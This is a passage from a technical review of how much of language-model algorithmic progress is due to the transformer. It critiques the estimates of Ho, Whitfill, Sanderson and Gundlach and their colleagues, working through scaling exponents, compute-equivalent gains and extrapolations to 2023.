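Whitfill also roughly estimated the size of the bias. Selection cannot affect experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, and these give a β of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' preprint. Since β is the denominator of β_year/β, Whitfill tentatively concludes that the preprint overstated algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine.

Whitfill's factor of nine applies to the yearly rate of progress. A gain of 22,000× over nine years is a logarithmic rate of 1.11 a year. Dividing that rate by nine leaves 0.12 a year, or a total gain of about 3×. Dividing the cumulative multiplier by nine would instead leave about 2,400×, which does not follow from Whitfill's calculation. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill as reducing estimated progress by "about an order of magnitude" directly after giving the 22,000× total, so readers could easily assume that the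 correction applies to the multiplier.

A total gain of 3× is hard to believe, because it would take only about 19 months at the pace Ho and colleagues found for models matching Megatron-LM. That pace does not depend on the fitted slope.

Whitfill's own formulas also suggest that selection cannot explain most of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37. The simulated biases imply that the datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.37 and no floor, that growth alone would have cut the loss by 30% a year. The coefficients in Ho and colleagues' NeurIPS version imply that more data and better algorithms together cut the data term by only about 6% a year. The missing floor is a more likely cause of much of the gap. Whitfill acknowledges that the two exponents could differ "for a great many reasons beyond selection bias".

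### What a wrong slope does to the transformer's share

Ho and colleagues converted both the transformer's effect and the yearly trend from loss into compute. In the approximation above, the logarithm of each gain is a drop in log loss divided by c. The share is one logarithm divided by the other, so c cancels. The calculations below start from the preprint's 4.6% drop in loss and the 22,000× total, and change only the slope:

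| Slope c | Transformer's gain | Total gain, 2014 to 2023 | Transformer's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 6.6× | 22,000× | 19% |
| 0.05 | 2.6× | 148× | 19% |
| 0.225 (nine times the first) | 1.2× | 3× | 19% |

The transformer's share of algorithmic progress is a comparison of two drops in loss. With a slope of 0.025, a 22,000× gain corresponds to a 22% lower loss at constant compute, and the transformer contributes a 4.6% reduction towards that. An error in the slope that affects both drops therefore cannot explain why the share is about 20% in one study and 72% in another.

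Anyone who corrects the total must also correct the transformer's gain. Dividing the logarithm of the published 9.6× gain by the logarithm of a corrected total of 3× gives a share of about 200%, which is absurd. The same mistake with a corrected total of 2,400× gives 29%, which looks plausible.

The cancellation is incomplete here because the two gains come from fits with different slopes. Ho and colleagues took the transformer's gain from a formula with a transformer term and the total gain from formulas without one. Adding the term lowered the exponent for data from 0.030 to 0.018 and raised the exponent for parameters from 0.083 to 0.117. If both gains came from the formula with the transformer term, its central coefficients would imply much faster progress from everything else, and the transformer's share would be about 9% (13% with the preprint's coefficients). These coefficients are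 too imprecise to make either figure a better estimate than the published share, but they show that the published share depends on combining different fits.

Selection can also affect the estimates of the transformer's contribution and of total progress differently. According to Whitfill's proof, it biases both the slope and the yearly coefficient. If developers with better algorithms used less data, the regression would attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, and the transformer's share would be too low. The transformer's coefficient could also be biased if the teams that adopted the architecture early were better at training models.

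The cancellation fails altogether if LSTMs and transformers have different slopes, because there is no single c to cancel. Gundlach and colleagues report such a difference in their experiments. With that difference, the transformer's percentage advantage in loss would grow with compute, but the formula behind the 20% and 23% keeps it constant.

### Separating time, compute and architecture

Transformers became common in the same years that training runs grew and other algorithms improved. If the advantage of transformers grows with compute, a fixed transformer coefficient measures only their average advantage. The estimated yearly trend can then include some of the rest, because later transformers were larger.

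Gundlach and colleagues go further, suggesting that the regular growth of compute may drive measured algorithmic progress more than the discovery of new methods does. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a gain that depends entirely on compute would look like steady progress over time, even if nobody invented anything new.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. If they are right, a regression that treats compute and algorithms as separate causes attributes to algorithms some progress that is ultimately due to compute.

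One way to reduce the confounding is to estimate the effect of compute only among models with the same training method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each containing four models of different sizes. Its slopes measure how much a combined benchmark score rises with the logarithm of compute, so they are not comparable with the exponents for loss:

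| Models used to estimate the slope | Slope | Yearly gain from better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7× |

The pooled slope is the highest because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and a comparison that ignores the models' dates attributes the gains from both to compute. This makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was. Whitfill's factor of nine came from the opposite error, a slope that was too low. The family-based method avoids the pooled slope's bias but has very little data, and the 95% intervals for the three families together range from 1× to 50× a year.

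Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Another option is to find something that changed developers' compute without affecting the quality of their algorithms, such as an unexpected shortage of chips.

The separation is harder still because there is little data from before 2017. There were no transformers in those years, so they would give the clearest evidence of how fast other architectures were improving. Instead, the fit has to rely heavily on LSTMs and other non-transformers from later years, when many researchers had moved on to transformers.

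Neither of the preprint's yearly coefficients is statistically significant on its own. Ho and colleagues estimated 0.004 for the parameter term (95% interval −0.058 to 0.032) and 0.036 for the data term (−0.002 to 0.080). The combined rate is still significant because the two estimates offset each other. This provides less reassurance about the transformer's estimated effect, because the fit must also separate that effect from these poorly determined trends.

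### Tokenizers and evaluation methods

Small differences in how researchers test models also become large when converted into compute. At a loss of 3 and a slope of 0.025, a 10% drop in perplexity is equivalent to about four times the compute. Ho and colleagues list several choices with effects of roughly this size:

- **Preprocessing.** WikiText-103 contains formatting left over from splitting the text into words. Undoing this before the test improved perplexity by about 10% in one case.
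- **Adaptation during the test.** Some models continue to adjust to the test text as they read it, which can help by a similar amount.
- **Stride.** Testers usually feed a long text to the model in overlapping windows, and the stride is how far each window moves. A larger stride saves computation but leaves less context for some predictions, which can raise perplexity by about 10%.

Not all of these choices favour newer models. Testers used larger strides as models grew, which would make recent transformers look worse than they are. Ho and colleagues expect most such differences to add noise rather than a consistent bias.

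The switch to word-fragment tokens, which coincided with the first transformer language models, is an exception. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier publications that better tokenizers gave a 1.68× gain, but they consider this figure too uncertain to include in their total. If the transformer coefficient includes all of that gain, the transformer's own contribution would be 5.7× instead of 9.6×, and its share would be 18% instead of 23%.

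### The robustness checks

Ho and colleagues tested many of these concerns by changing the formula or the data and estimating the halving time again:

| Change to the main analysis | Halving time in months | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| Add a term for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 (90%) |
| Add a floor | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 (90%) |
| Use only models trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text | 5.7 | 1.7 to 12.6 (90%) |
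| Include all models from each paper and allow for their similarity | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 (90%) |
| Count repeated passes through the data, with diminishing returns | 5.8 | 2.4 to 16.4 (95%) |
| Count every pass in full | 1.7 | −7.3 to 20.2 (95%) |

The last two rows assume a single pass wherever a paper does not report the number of passes. When every pass is counted in full, the fit no longer shows a statistically significant improvement in algorithms. The same check in the preprint gave 9.1 months, with an interval of 4.8 to 16.9, so corrections to the data changed the result drastically. Ho and colleagues suspect that the single-pass assumption causes the problem, because it disappears when they drop the roughly 100 models with missing information.

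The other checks support a halving time of around half a year, and they deal reasonably well with the objections about vocabulary and about several models coming from one paper. They don't address selection, because every fit still assumes that a developer's choice of data and model size is unrelated to the unobserved quality of its algorithms. They also don't test the transformer's coefficient, and Ho and colleagues think the choice of formula may add fairly large uncertainty to it.

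## Earlier and smaller direct comparisons

When one team trains both architectures on the same data, the selection problem that Whitfill describes largely disappears. Several groups compared architectures this way before 2025, though often on tasks other than language modelling. Others used the training compute reported in earlier papers to calculate the transformer's gain. The experiments give conflicting results on whether a better architecture only lowers the loss by a fixed proportion or also makes it fall faster as compute grows.

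### Why the exponent matters

Suppose that an LSTM's reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute, and that a transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP has a compute-equivalent gain of 10×. If the transformer has the same exponent, its curve is lower but no steeper, and the gain is 10× at every budget. If its exponent is 0.18, the two curves spread apart. These invented figures set the transformer's reducible loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1:

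| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM's reducible loss | Transformer's, exponent 0.15 | Gain | Transformer's, exponent 0.18 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.41 | 1.00 | 10× | 1.00 | 10× |
| 10²⁰ | 0.71 | 0.50 | 10× | 0.44 | 25× |
| 10²³ | 0.25 | 0.18 | 10× | 0.13 | 100× |

The gain grows as C^0.2, where 0.2 is the ratio of the exponents minus one (0.18/0.15 − 1), so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.6. The gain shrinks as compute falls. The transformer with the steeper exponent would only equal the LSTM at 10¹³ FLOP and would do worse below that.

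A difference like this is hard to detect in small experiments. Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, the steeper exponent lowers the transformer's reducible loss by only an extra 13%. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the same gap in exponents is the difference between a 10× gain and a 100× gain.

### Recurrent networks on word prediction

Early evidence for a shared exponent came from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu. They trained models on increasingly large samples of the same dataset and searched for the best model size for each sample. For word prediction, they used 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word Dataset, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They compared two- and four-layer LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which transform the hidden state several times for each word.

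The loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with almost the same exponent in every case (0.0656, give or take 1%). Four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% less accurate than two-layer ones but improved at the same relative rate. In speech recognition, two systems with quite different designs also shared an exponent, 0.299. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures shift the curve without making it steeper. If so, researchers can test new architectures on small datasets and expect the same relative gains on large ones.

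All the language models in the experiment were recurrent, so it could not show whether a transformer would have a different exponent. The exponents also describe improvement with data rather than with compute. The best model size grew as the amount of data to the power 0.69 for a two-layer LSTM and 0.78 for a four-layer LSTM. If compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by words, loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.039 for the two-layer model and 0.037 for the four-layer model. This small difference does not appear in a comparison by data alone.

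In their character-level models, switching to the Adam optimiser lowered the loss by about 5% for a given amount of data, but the best models then needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters.

### Matching old translation systems

At OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much compute newer models needed to match older ones. One of their cases was English-to-French translation. They put the training compute of Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014, at 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The smaller of the two original transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in all and, according to its developers, matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through training. The gain is therefore

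4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61×

This is the 61× figure that Ho and colleagues cite. Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a 60× gain, but that figure probably comes from this calculation too, since Ho and colleagues' own estimate was 7× to 10×.

Hernandez and Brown compared the two systems at the same translation quality without retraining either, but the gain still includes every other improvement that developers made between 2014 and 2017. They calculated a gain of only 9× against GNMT, a stronger LSTM system that Google had introduced a year before the transformer. Training GNMT took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the larger transformer matched its quality after 68% of a run of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The gain therefore changes almost sevenfold with the choice of baseline, though the two comparisons also require different levels of translation quality.

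Both gains could be too high, because the calculation includes the older system's entire training run but counts the transformer's compute only until it catches up. Hernandez and Brown describe this effect in image recognition, where they found a 44× gain over AlexNet. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and counting only those 62 passes would have reduced the gain to 30×.

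The operation counts are also approximate. Vaswani and colleagues, whose paper supplied the figure for GNMT, estimated operations by multiplying training time by the number of graphics processors and an assumed sustained speed per processor. If a recurrent network left the processors idle for longer than this assumes, its operation count is too high, and some of the transformer's speed advantage would appear as a reduction in operations.

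### Early and late tokens

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers as language models on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and plotted the loss against the number of parameters outside the embeddings. LSTMs did as well as transformers of the same size on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later tokens.

The likely reason is the LSTM's fixed-size memory, which attention does not rely on. The advantage could well grow with scale. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's loss falls steadily with a token's position in the passage, and falls faster in larger models. They also found that models learn short-range patterns before long-range ones. A small model trained only briefly gets little from distant text, so forgetting that text hurts an LSTM of that size less than it hurts a larger one.

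This is a plausible mechanism for a steeper curve, but Kaplan and colleagues did not convert the LSTM's disadvantage into a compute-equivalent gain. They compared models by parameters, which can give a different ranking from comparing them by compute. For example, recurrent transformers, which use the same parameters more than once per token, did slightly better than ordinary transformers of equal size but slightly worse at equal compute. This is less of a problem for LSTMs because they use each parameter about once per token, as ordinary transformers do, so models of equal size need similar compute if they train on the same number of tokens.

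The better-known finding in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", that architectural details hardly matter, is about the shape of a transformer, such as its depth and width, and does not mean that LSTMs and transformers are interchangeable.

### A steeper curve for speech

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, reported different exponents for LSTMs and transformers. They trained models on 23,000 hours of voice commands and queries to predict sound from the sound before it. The recordings had 100 frames per second, and the models predicted ten frames at a time. All the models had the same kind of input and output stages, with a stack of either LSTM or transformer layers between them. Both architectures used the same optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule, and each had the width-to-depth ratio that suited it best. The transformers had 2 to 11 layers,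 which works out at roughly 0.4 million to 66 million parameters in those layers.

Droppo and Elibol recorded the loss throughout training and fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute. The curves for LSTMs and transformers had the same floor, 0.306. The loss above that floor fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so halving it took about 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times as much with a transformer. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected transformers to overtake them as models grew.

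With these exponents, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's gain by about 1.5, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by about 12. However, Droppo and Elibol gave no margins of error for the exponents, and they trained both architectures with the same learning-rate schedule, which may have suited one better than the other. Their loss measured the error in predicted sound features, so the exponents may not apply to text.

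### A shared exponent for translation

A year later, a team mostly from Google found almost no such difference in translation. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained three kinds of model, each with about 300 million parameters, on between 1 million and 512 million pairs of English and German sentences. The baseline was a transformer with an encoder and a decoder. Another model kept the transformer encoder but had an LSTM decoder, and the third was a transformer with only a decoder. The team matched the training settings as closely as possible. It then fitted the formula

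L = a(1/D + c)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, a sets the level of the curve, and c reflects the limited capacity of the model. One exponent, p = 0.285, fitted all three.

While data is the main constraint, a shared exponent p means that a worse architecture needs a fixed multiple of the data, (a₁/a₂)^(1/p), to reach any given loss. The value of a was 2.011 for the hybrid with the LSTM decoder and 1.969 for the baseline, so the hybrid needed only about 8% more data. Bansal and colleagues mention theoretical work that may explain the shared exponent. It suggests that the exponent depends on how many independent dimensions the data has, in which case architecture would have little effect on it.

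This result contradicts the speech study less than it appears to. The hybrid still had a transformer encoder, and Bansal and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not hold for very different architectures. The text was also short, with about 54 tokens per sentence pair in the largest dataset, whereas the LSTMs that Kaplan and colleagues trained were weak mainly on tokens late in much longer passages.

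The two studies also measured different exponents. Bansal and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and increased the data, whereas Droppo and Elibol measured the effect of compute while allowing the best model size to change. A fixed-size model eventually reaches the limit of its capacity. The fitted coefficients imply that, with unlimited data, the hybrid's loss would settle at about 0.97 and the baseline's at about 0.87.

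The compute exponent depends on the exponents for both parameters and data, and with the corrected Chinchilla constants it is about 0.18 for transformers. If an LSTM had the same data exponent but made poorer use of extra parameters, with a parameter exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.348, its compute exponent would be 0.15. The invented example above uses these two compute exponents, so the transformer's gain could rise from 10× to 100× even if both architectures responded identically to more data.

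Gundlach and colleagues later measured compute exponents for both architectures on ordinary text, which researchers need to tell whether the gain grows in language modelling.

### Compute-dependent advances

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago examined a policy question, whether restrictions on advanced chips could stop language models from improving. They call an advance compute-independent if it brings similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it brings a large benefit at high compute but little benefit, or even harm, at low compute.

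They classify the transformer as compute-dependent. They cite Droppo and Elibol's finding that LSTMs are more efficient at small sizes, and argue that attention is compute-heavy for small models while parallel training benefits large ones. But parallel training saves time, and their measure of gain counts operations. They assign a gain of only 1× to FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention on graphics processors, for this same reason.

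Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain is between 20× and 50×. They did not measure this. They took the training costs of translation systems from Vaswani and colleagues and divided them:

- **Lower figure.** An earlier system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the smaller transformer 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a ratio of 23.
- **Upper figure.** An ensemble of ConvS2S models took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the larger transformer 2.3 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of 52.

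The estimate therefore applies to budgets of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Neither ratio measures the gain over an LSTM well, because ConvS2S is convolutional and an ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models, which takes considerably more compute.

The lower figure may rest on a misreading. Sanderson and colleagues describe the 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP system as the best earlier one for English to French. But Vaswani and colleagues write that their larger transformer used less than a quarter of the training compute of the previous best model for that pair, so that model must have used more than 9.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 9× gain over GNMT is a more direct comparison with an LSTM, although it too relies on published compute figures.

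Sanderson and colleagues also estimated the gains from six later or smaller advances. If all these gains multiplied, the transformer's log share would be 36 to 46%. This is well above Ho and colleagues' share, but the list is only a selection of prominent advances. In the newsletter article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, team member Josephson (2025) attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to compute-dependent advances. On a logarithmic scale, the team's published estimates give 86 to 89%.

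Their paper also cites Ho and colleagues as finding that the transformer accounts for "nearly 20% of language modeling improvements since 2015", but that 20% is a share of only the gains from better algorithms.

### The nanoGPT experiments

Sanderson and colleagues did run experiments, but every model in them was a transformer. They used nanoGPT, a compact implementation of GPT-2, at two sizes of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained on web text for 50,000 steps, whereas training a full-size nanoGPT model to convergence takes about 600,000. The team made one change at a time and compared how many steps the changed model and the baseline needed to reach the same loss:

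| Change | Classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (heads share keys and values) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (positions use only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation (rescales values within a layer) | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
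| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode position) | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The three independent changes together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues take the rising figures for multi-query and sparse attention as support for their classification. But the supposedly compute-independent gains should have stayed about the same, and the combined gain instead fell by almost half. Every figure in the table moved towards 1×, which could equally mean that all these changes matter less in larger models.

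Two of the gains also conflict with the reported losses. In the larger models, the baseline's lowest loss was 3.542, compared with 3.535 for multi-query attention and 3.418 for sparse attention. A model that ends below the baseline's loss must have matched it within the 50,000 steps, so by the team's definition both gains should be at least 1×. The difference for multi-query attention is too small to mean much, though, because Kaplan and colleagues found that loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point.

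Josephson acknowledges that the classifications relied partly on a reading of the literature instead of tests at many scales. The transformer's classification relied entirely on the literature, because the team trained no LSTM for comparison.

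## A controlled experiment with LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text and measured how much compute each needed to reach a given loss. They published the results in November 2025 and revised them in November 2026. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, also worked on the study by Ho and colleagues.

In the experiment, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as an up-to-date transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The 72% share depends on a much larger gain of 352×, which the team obtained by extrapolating the measured trends to a training run roughly 65,000 times as large as its own largest.

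### The three models

The LSTM has a single layer with the standard gates. Most of its settings come from Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, who tuned LSTM language models with about 10 million parameters in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, but one layer did better at the smallest and largest sizes they tested.

The researchers switched off dropout, which was part of the 2017 recipe. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset, but their models had enough fresh text that memorising was not a danger. Without dropout, the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They kept a common shortcut for recurrent networks, in which each update to the parameters takes account of only about the last 32 tokens. These details do not establish whether this LSTM is a strong enough baseline for comparison with the transformer.

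The team built two transformers. The Modern Transformer has the design choices that developers had settled on by the early 2020s. The Retro Transformer reverses four of them and so resembles the 2017 design:

| Component | Retro Transformer | Modern Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function in the feed-forward stage | GeLU | SwiGLU, which adds a gate |
| Normalisation | Layer normalisation after each stage | RMSNorm, a simpler version, before each stage |
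| Position of each word | Fixed sinusoidal codes, added to the embeddings | Rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys |
| Learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) | Falls with the square root of the number of steps | Falls along a cosine curve |

The step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer is meant to capture the change of architecture, and the step from the Retro to the Modern Transformer is meant to capture later refinements.

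### Data, sizes and tuning

All the models were trained on C4, a public collection of cleaned web pages, split into tokens by GPT-2's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 50,257. Each passage was 128 tokens long, and each batch contained 64 passages. These passages are short, and LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens, so the experiment may understate the transformer's advantage on long texts.

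Each architecture came in eight widths, from 32 to 256 (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network). The transformers grew deeper as they grew wider, with one layer for every 16 units of width, and had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTMs stayed at one layer and had between 1.6 million and 11.2 million. At these sizes, most of a model's parameters are in its embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In an LSTM of width 64, the table holds about 3.2 million of the 3.3 million parameters, which leaves very few for the recurrent network itself.

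A comparison like this is fair only if each architecture has a suitable learning rate, so the team put the same effort into tuning all three designs. For each one, they tested rates between 0.001 and 0.1 on at least four model sizes, then searched more finely around the best rates. They fitted a trend to the best rate at each width and used it to set the rate for every size.

Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter, but Gundlach and colleagues used 40. They recorded the loss throughout training and built each design's compute frontier from the lowest loss that any model of that design reached at each amount of compute. Stopping a model too early leaves a gap in the frontier, but training it for too long does no harm, because a larger model then reaches a lower loss with the same compute. The largest transformer was trained on about 1.2 billion tokens, which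 took 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual 6ND estimate.

### Removing one component at a time

Before comparing architectures across scales, the team tried to account for the 22,000× total from Ho and colleagues by adding up individual innovations. They took a Modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the variants could reach. They tuned each variant over at least three learning rates. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of 200, so these models were still very poor at predicting text.

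| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Better learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05× |
| Layer normalisation to RMSNorm, both before each stage | 1.09× |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Sinusoidal to rotary position codes | 1.44× |
| Stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimiser, to AdamW, a version of Adam | 1.67× |
| RMSNorm after each stage to RMSNorm before it | 1.87× |

Most of the gains are small, and a few changes account for most of the improvement. The figure for rotary embeddings falls between the 1.35× and 1.87× that Sanderson and colleagues measured in somewhat larger transformers. The gains also overlap. The individual gains from the four changes that separate the Retro from the Modern Transformer multiply to 3.55×, but the team measured a combined gain of only 1.33×.

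Innovations that the team did not test could not close the gap either. The team used other publications to estimate gains of about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Including these gains brought the total at small scale to about 60× in the first version of the paper, and would bring it to 76× with the revised measurements. Both totals are hundreds of times smaller than 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some of the innovations produced much larger gains in larger models.

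### Three fitted curves

To test this, they subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses on each compute frontier and fitted a power law to the points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The reducible losses were:

LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Retro Transformer: 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

Modern Transformer: 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The exponents matter more than the leading numbers, which are only the losses the formulas predict for a single operation of training. Given these exponents, the LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much compute to halve its reducible loss, the Retro Transformer about 2,400 times and the Modern Transformer about 1,700 times.

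The next table gives the results of these formulas at several compute budgets. The gains in the last two columns show how many times the transformer's compute an LSTM would need to reach the same loss. The 10¹⁸ FLOP row and all rows below it are extrapolations.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's reducible loss | Retro | Modern | Gain, LSTM to Retro | Gain, LSTM to Modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
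| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 14× | 15× |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.88 | 2.30 | 2.26 | 29× | 37× |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.47 | 1.87 | 1.83 | 62× | 91× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.81 | 1.24 | 1.19 | 280× | 540× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1.31 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 1,400× | 3,600× |

Because the published exponents are rounded, these gains differ slightly from the team's. At a loss of 5.3, for example, the LSTM is 6.8× behind the Modern Transformer according to the formulas, while the team reports 7.9×.

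The gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer grows as C^0.33, slightly more than doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the later refinements barely changed how the architecture scales. The advantage of Adam over stochastic gradient descent also stayed roughly constant.

This supports the view of Sanderson and colleagues that the transformer is a compute-dependent advance. They also noticed that every compute-dependent advance they examined altered the attention mechanism, though they could not explain why. The new results fit that pattern reasonably well, since replacing recurrence with attention changed the exponent, while a set of mostly unrelated refinements barely changed it.

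Even at small scale, the size of the gap depends on how one measures it. At a loss of 5.3, comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives the Modern Transformer a 5.9× advantage over the LSTM and 2.7× over the Retro Transformer. The ratio of these figures puts the Retro Transformer only 2.2× ahead of the LSTM. The corresponding figures from the fitted curves, 7.9× and 1.33×, put it about 6× ahead. The Modern Transformer's total advantage over the LSTM is similar with both methods, but much less of it is attributable to the architecture when individual runs are compared.

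### Comparison with earlier estimates

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77× for the compute budgets of 2017. They compare their results with a 60× gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, but that figure appears to be the 61× that Hernandez and Brown calculated for translation. Ho and colleagues' own estimates were much lower, at 7.2× and later 9.6×.

The correct figures reverse the pattern of agreement and disagreement that Gundlach and colleagues' comparison suggests. The 7.9× gain they measured in tiny models is almost the same as the estimate Ho and colleagues made from published results, but that estimate was meant for large models. At 10²² FLOP, Ho and colleagues put the gain at 8.4×, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at 352× for a slightly larger budget.

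The translation systems offer a rough check on the extrapolated curve, because they were much larger than anything in the experiment. The smaller original transformer matched the LSTM system Seq2Seq after about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that budget the formulas predict a gain of 55×, close to the 61× that Hernandez and Brown found. The larger transformer matched GNMT, a stronger LSTM system, after about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the formulas predict a gain of roughly 150× but the actual gain was 9×. This second comparison doesn't refute the curve, because translation is a different task and GNMT was far more elaborate than a one-layer LSTM. It does suggest that a gain in the hundreds may depend on comparing the transformer with a plain LSTM.

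### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues set the 2023 training budget at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, based on the trend among notable models. They call this the frontier, but the largest models of the time used far more. Chinchilla had already used about 45 times as much in 2022. Readers can use the rounded formulas to follow how they convert the curves into a share of algorithmic progress.

1. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Retro Transformer has a reducible loss of 74.9 × (1.3 × 10²²)^(−0.089), or 0.806. Adding the floor of 1.9 gives a loss of about 2.7.

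2. An LSTM reaches the same reducible loss when 39.7 · C^(−0.067) = 0.806. C^0.067 must then be 49.3, and C is 49.3^(1/0.067), or about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

3. The ratio of the two budgets is about 1,400. With unrounded exponents, the team gets 1,309×.

4. The formula for the Retro Transformer assumes that developers divide compute in the best way between a larger model and more data. Before 2022 they generally followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, which favoured larger models too strongly. Correcting this was a separate advance, worth 3.7× at this budget. Dividing 1,309 by 3.7 leaves about 352× for the step from the LSTM to a transformer trained in the old way.

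5. Innovations whose gain does not depend on scale contribute another 2.6×. This is roughly the 1.33× between the Retro and Modern Transformers multiplied by 2× for mixture-of-experts models.

Multiplying 352, 3.7 and 2.6 gives about 3,390; the team reports 3,360×, calculated before rounding the factors. On a log scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total (log 352 / log 3,360), the better division of compute for 16%, and everything else for 12%.

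The 1,400× gain in step 3 assumes that the transformer is trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. This suits a historical question, since developers did train transformers at that scale, but it makes the gain larger. If the LSTM had that compute instead, a Retro Transformer could match it with about 1/230 as much, so the gain would be 230×. Both figures come from the same pair of curves, and they differ because the gain grows with scale.

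The treatment of the later refinements in step 5 is also open to question. The team counts them as a constant gain because the two transformer curves are nearly parallel, but a difference of 0.004 in the exponents adds up over such a long extrapolation. According to the rounded formulas, the Modern Transformer is 3,600× ahead of the LSTM at this budget. Allowing for mixture-of-experts models would raise the total to about 7,200×, and the transformer's 352× would be 66% of that on a logarithmic scale. Rounding could account for part of the discrepancy.

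### How much the exponents matter

The largest transformer in the experiment used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the transformer's curve has to hold for nearly five more orders of magnitude. The LSTM's curve has to hold even further, because an LSTM would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the transformer in step 2, more than seven orders of magnitude beyond any LSTM in the experiment.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how their total responds to a 25% change in the gap between the exponents. This corresponds to moving the LSTM's exponent by about 10%, from 0.067 to roughly 0.060 or 0.074. They did the calculation in two ways:

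| What stays fixed | Total with a smaller gap | Total with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| The LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485× | 35,860× |
| The coefficient in the LSTM's formula | 17× | 2.16 million× |

The ranges differ so much because the coefficient is the predicted reducible loss at a budget of one FLOP, 16 orders of magnitude below the data. If the coefficient stays at 39.7 while the exponent changes, the predicted losses change even for models that the team trained. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM's reducible loss would be 2.6 or 4.3 instead of 3.4. A loss of 2.6 would be lower than that of either transformer, contrary to the experiment's results. The low total of 17× is also smaller than the 29× gap that the team observed directly.

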